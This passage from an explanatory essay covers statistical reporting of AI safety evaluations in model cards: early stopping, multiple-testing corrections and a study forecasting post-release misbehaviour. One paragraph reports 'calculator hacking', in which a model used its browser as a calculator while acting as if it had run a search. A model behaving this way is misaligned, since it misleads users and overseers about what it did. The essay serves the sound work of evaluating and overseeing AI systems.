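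Anthropic states that its results come from the final versions of the models unless a section specifies otherwise. This matters for a halted run because a developer could otherwise combine answers from before and after a patch.

OpenAI's card begins with a change log. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the original test. The same day, it noted that it had updated some alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions. A change log is also a good place to report answers that arrive after an evaluator stops a run, because readers can then see both the original result and the later one. Google's index gives only one date for each card and does not describe what changed.

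Anthropic's card also shows how to report an inconclusive result. In a test of its ability to run influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its risk thresholds. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and measured success against simulated people. Evaluators could use the same label after a futility stop, instead of having to report every result as a pass or a fail.

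### A safety forecast with tests registered in advance

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) came close to the standard that CONSORT sets for trials. A team at OpenAI tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply from each and had the new model write another. An AI grader then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the team used the rate of each kind as its forecast.

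For the release of GPT-5.4, the team registered its hypotheses and statistical tests on a public website. It also fixed the period for measuring the real rates, from 7 to 21 days after release, so nobody could end the measurement when the numbers looked good. The hypotheses were:

- **H1:** The forecasts are more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates will continue.
- **H2:** The forecasts are more accurate than ones from OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts.
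- **H3:** No new kind of misbehaviour occurs in about 0.003% or more of replies.

The analysis changed twice, and Williams and colleagues published the p-values for every version:

| Version | p-value for H1 | p-value for H2 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised after release, before the team saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after the team saw the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

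The last version corrected two mistakes. One had made the difficult-prompt forecasts look worse than they were. The other was a typo that gave the previous model's rate for one kind of misbehaviour as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Both corrections made the team's own method look less impressive, but Williams and colleagues still write that the final H2 result "should not be described as confirmatory".

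They are right to be strict. Researchers who already know the outcome may look harder for some mistakes than for others, and nobody can calculate how often that would produce p < 0.05 by chance. An unplanned halt has no valid p-value for the same reason. Here the corrections went against the team, so deliberate selection is unlikely, but the test's original false-positive rate is no longer guaranteed.

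The final p-value is also close to the limit. The H2 test compares the two forecasting methods on nine kinds of misbehaviour. If neither method were better, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one, which gives 2^9, or 512, equally likely patterns. The average advantage is at least as large as the observed one in 24 of them, so the p-value is 24/512, or 0.047. Two more such patterns would have raised it to 0.051.

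A reader who saw only the last row of the table would know that H2 had reached p < 0.05, but not that its p-value had been 0.13 and then 0.006. An evaluator could use the same format to report interim looks, with one row for each look that took place.

For H3, the team had to allow for several new kinds of misbehaviour appearing at once. A kind with a true rate of 0.00286% would appear about 20 times in the team's sample of roughly 700,000 replies, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The team assumed that there would be at most ten new kinds and that its audit would find any that appeared at least ten times. The chance of missing at least one is therefore at most 10 × 0.5%, or 5%. If the team had allowed for only one new kind, the same 5% limit would have covered rates down to about 0.0022%.

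The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. How much this proves depends on the assumption that the audit catches everything that appears ten times. The main evidence for this assumption comes from a single behaviour in an earlier model, which Williams and colleagues showed their audit would have caught before release. In this behaviour, called "calculator hacking", the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

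### Why one evaluation's error limit doesn't cover the whole card

Williams and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction to divide a 5% error limit among ten possible kinds of misbehaviour. A card that reports many evaluations has the same multiple-testing problem. In Anthropic's September card, the capabilities chapter alone lists more than 30 benchmarks, and other chapters contain many more tests.

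Suppose a card reports 40 safety tests, one for each kind of harm, each with a 5% error limit. If the model is exactly at the unacceptable rate for every kind and the tests are independent, two tests will pass by mistake on average. The chance of at least one mistaken pass is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. If the tests share prompts or graders, their mistakes may occur together, which changes the 87% but not the average of two.

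A Bonferroni correction lowers the limit for each test to 0.05/40, or 0.00125, which brings the chance of any false pass back to at most 5%. To show that a rate is below 1%, a single analysis then needs 666 harmless answers in a row instead of 299.

The 400/1,000 plan can't meet this limit, because even 0 of 400 has a p-value of 0.018. An evaluator could instead look after 700 and 1,000 answers, and allow no harmful answers at the first look and one at the second. For a model at the 1% rate:

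- The chance of passing at 700 answers is 0.99^700, or 0.00088.
- The chance of one harmful answer in the first 700 and none in the next 300 is 0.00031.

The sum is 0.00119, just within the limit. But a model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass only 75% of the time, compared with 99.7% under the original plan. This large drop comes from correcting for all 40 tests, and it can be avoided in several ways.

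An evaluator can name a few main tests in advance and divide the 5% error limit among them. With three main tests, each has a limit of 1.67%. Zero harmful answers in 400 would narrowly miss that limit, so the original plan would need 408 harmless answers. The card can still report the other 37 tests, but without claiming that the 5% limit covers them.

Another method puts the tests in a fixed order. Each test uses the full 5% significance level, and the evaluator stops making claims after the first failure. To produce a false claim, the model must pass the first test it should have failed, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The method works well when the evaluator expects a model to pass nearly everything, but one failure early in the order rules out every later claim. If Williams and colleagues had used this method with H1 first, the failure of H1 would have ended the testing before H2.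 A Bonferroni correction for those two hypotheses would also have ruled out the final H2 result, since its p-value of 0.047 is above the corrected threshold of 0.025.

No correction is needed if the only claim is that the model passes every test. OpenAI makes this kind of claim about its tests with difficult prompts when it writes that Astra performed "on par with or better than" its predecessor across all safety evaluations. To support such a claim statistically, though, every test must show that the new model is not worse than its predecessor by more than a stated margin.

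Running many tests can also make a model look worse than it is. If two models are equally safe, 40 comparisons at the two-sided 0.05 level will on average produce one significant result against the new model and one in its favour. A single significant decline in a long model card is therefore a reason to repeat that test with new prompts before concluding that the model has become less safe.

Readers can't make these corrections unless the model card gives the total number of tests, including those the developer left out. If a developer ran 60 tests and published the best 40, dividing by 40 instead of 60 would make the correction too small.

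### Wording for a stop at the first look

Suppose a run under the 400/1,000 plan stops at its first look with no harmful answers. The card could report it like this:

> We planned to test up to 1,000 prompts, drawn at random from our test set, with one answer to each. We planned to analyse the answers after 400 and after 1,000, with at most a 5% chance across both analyses of passing a model whose rate of harmful answers is 1% or more. We stopped after 400 because none of the answers was harmful, which was our condition for stopping. The rate of harmful answers on these prompts is below 0.75% (one-sided 95% limit; p = 0.018 against a rate of 1% or more). This was the first analysis, so neither number needs adjustment. The 5% error limit applies to this evaluation only.

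Readers can tell from the planned total that the run stopped early, which they couldn't tell from "0 of 400" alone. With the times of the looks and the stopping condition, they can confirm that the result crossed the boundary. To recalculate the overall error, they also need the condition at the second look (at most four harmful answers in 1,000). That can go in a table or an appendix.

"One answer to each" rules out repeated attempts at the same prompts. Because the prompts were selected at random, the first 400 are representative of the whole test set.

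The wording includes "on these prompts" because real use can differ from the test. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would engage in calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one.

The upper limit comes first because it is more useful to most readers than the p-value. The last sentence keeps readers from applying the 5% to the whole card. An evaluator that did correct for other tests should give the corrected limit instead.

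Six sentences are too many for each row of a summary table with dozens of tests. A short version could be "0 harmful in 400 of 1,000 planned; stopped at look 1 of 2; 95% upper limit 0.75%", with all six sentences in an appendix.

### Wording for a stop at a later look

To show an early stop at a later look, we can add a third look to the plan, after 1,500 answers. If the plan allows at most seven harmful answers at that point, the overall error rises from 0.042 to 0.049, which is still within the 5% limit. Suppose the run stops at the second look:

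> We planned to test up to 1,500 prompts, drawn at random from our test set, with one answer to each. After 400, 1,000 and 1,500 answers, we would look at the results, and would stop and claim a harmful rate below 1% if at most 0, 4 or 7 answers, respectively, were harmful. The chance of wrongly making this claim at any look was at most 5%. At the first look, 1 of 400 answers was harmful, so we continued. At the second, 3 of 1,000 were harmful, so we stopped. Adjusted for the first look (using stagewise ordering), the one-sided 95% upper limit on the harmful rate is 0.87% and the p-value is 0.025. The unadjusted p-value is 0.010, and the raw harmful rate is 0.3%.

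The main addition is the result of the first look, which shows that the evaluator followed the plan and lets readers see how the count changed between looks. If the first look had found no harmful answers, the run should have stopped there, and readers would want to know why there was a second look.

The report has to name the ordering because the adjusted p-value and upper limit depend on it. Under stagewise ordering, the planned third look doesn't change either number.

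Readers can compare the unadjusted p-value (0.010) with the threshold at the second look (0.029, for 4 of 1,000), and the adjusted p-value (0.025) with the 5% limit for the whole plan. A developer reporting only the bound should write "p < 0.05 over all three planned looks" so that readers don't mistake it for an ordinary p-value.

The sentence labels 0.3% as the raw rate so that readers don't mistake it for an adjusted estimate. An evaluator who calculates a median-unbiased estimate can report it beside the raw rate.

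### Wording for an unplanned halt

The most difficult result to report is one that looks like a pass but came from an unplanned stop. Suppose an evaluator planned a single analysis of 1,000 answers, watched the count and stopped after 628:

> We planned a single analysis of 1,000 answers but stopped after 628, of which 2 were harmful. We were watching the count and stopped because it looked good. We had no rule for stopping early, so we give no p-value or confidence limit, and we do not claim that the rate of harmful answers is below 1%. The result is inconclusive. We will collect the other 372 answers and report the planned analysis in the change log.

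The count stays in because readers can still use it, for example in a Bayesian analysis or to plan a new test. The statement that the evaluator was watching the results explains why there is no p-value. The ordinary p-value for 2 harmful answers in 628 is just under 0.05, and if the card printed it, many readers would treat the result as a pass even if a caveat followed.

"Inconclusive" is better than "failed", because the run gives no good evidence that the rate is above 1%. In the last sentence, the evaluator explains how it will fix the problem. If it has no budget to continue, it should say instead that the run is over.

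The wording can make a stronger claim if the halt had nothing to do with the results. Suppose an outage ends a run under the 400/1,000 plan:

> An outage ended the run after 700 of the 1,000 planned answers, and 2 of those 700 were harmful. We had already done the planned look at 400 answers, when 1 was harmful, and nobody had seen any later results before the outage. We treated the 700 answers as the final look and recalculated its threshold, which allowed at most 2 harmful answers. After adjustment for the first look (stagewise ordering), the one-sided 95% upper limit on the harmful rate is 0.95%, and the p-value against a rate of 1% or more is 0.039.

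The evaluator should support this account with evidence such as the server's error log and a record of who opened the results. A tool that logs when and why sampling stopped, as optstop does, can supply some of this evidence. The evaluator also needs to report the recalculated threshold. Otherwise, readers might assume that a run with three or four harmful answers in 700 would also have passed.
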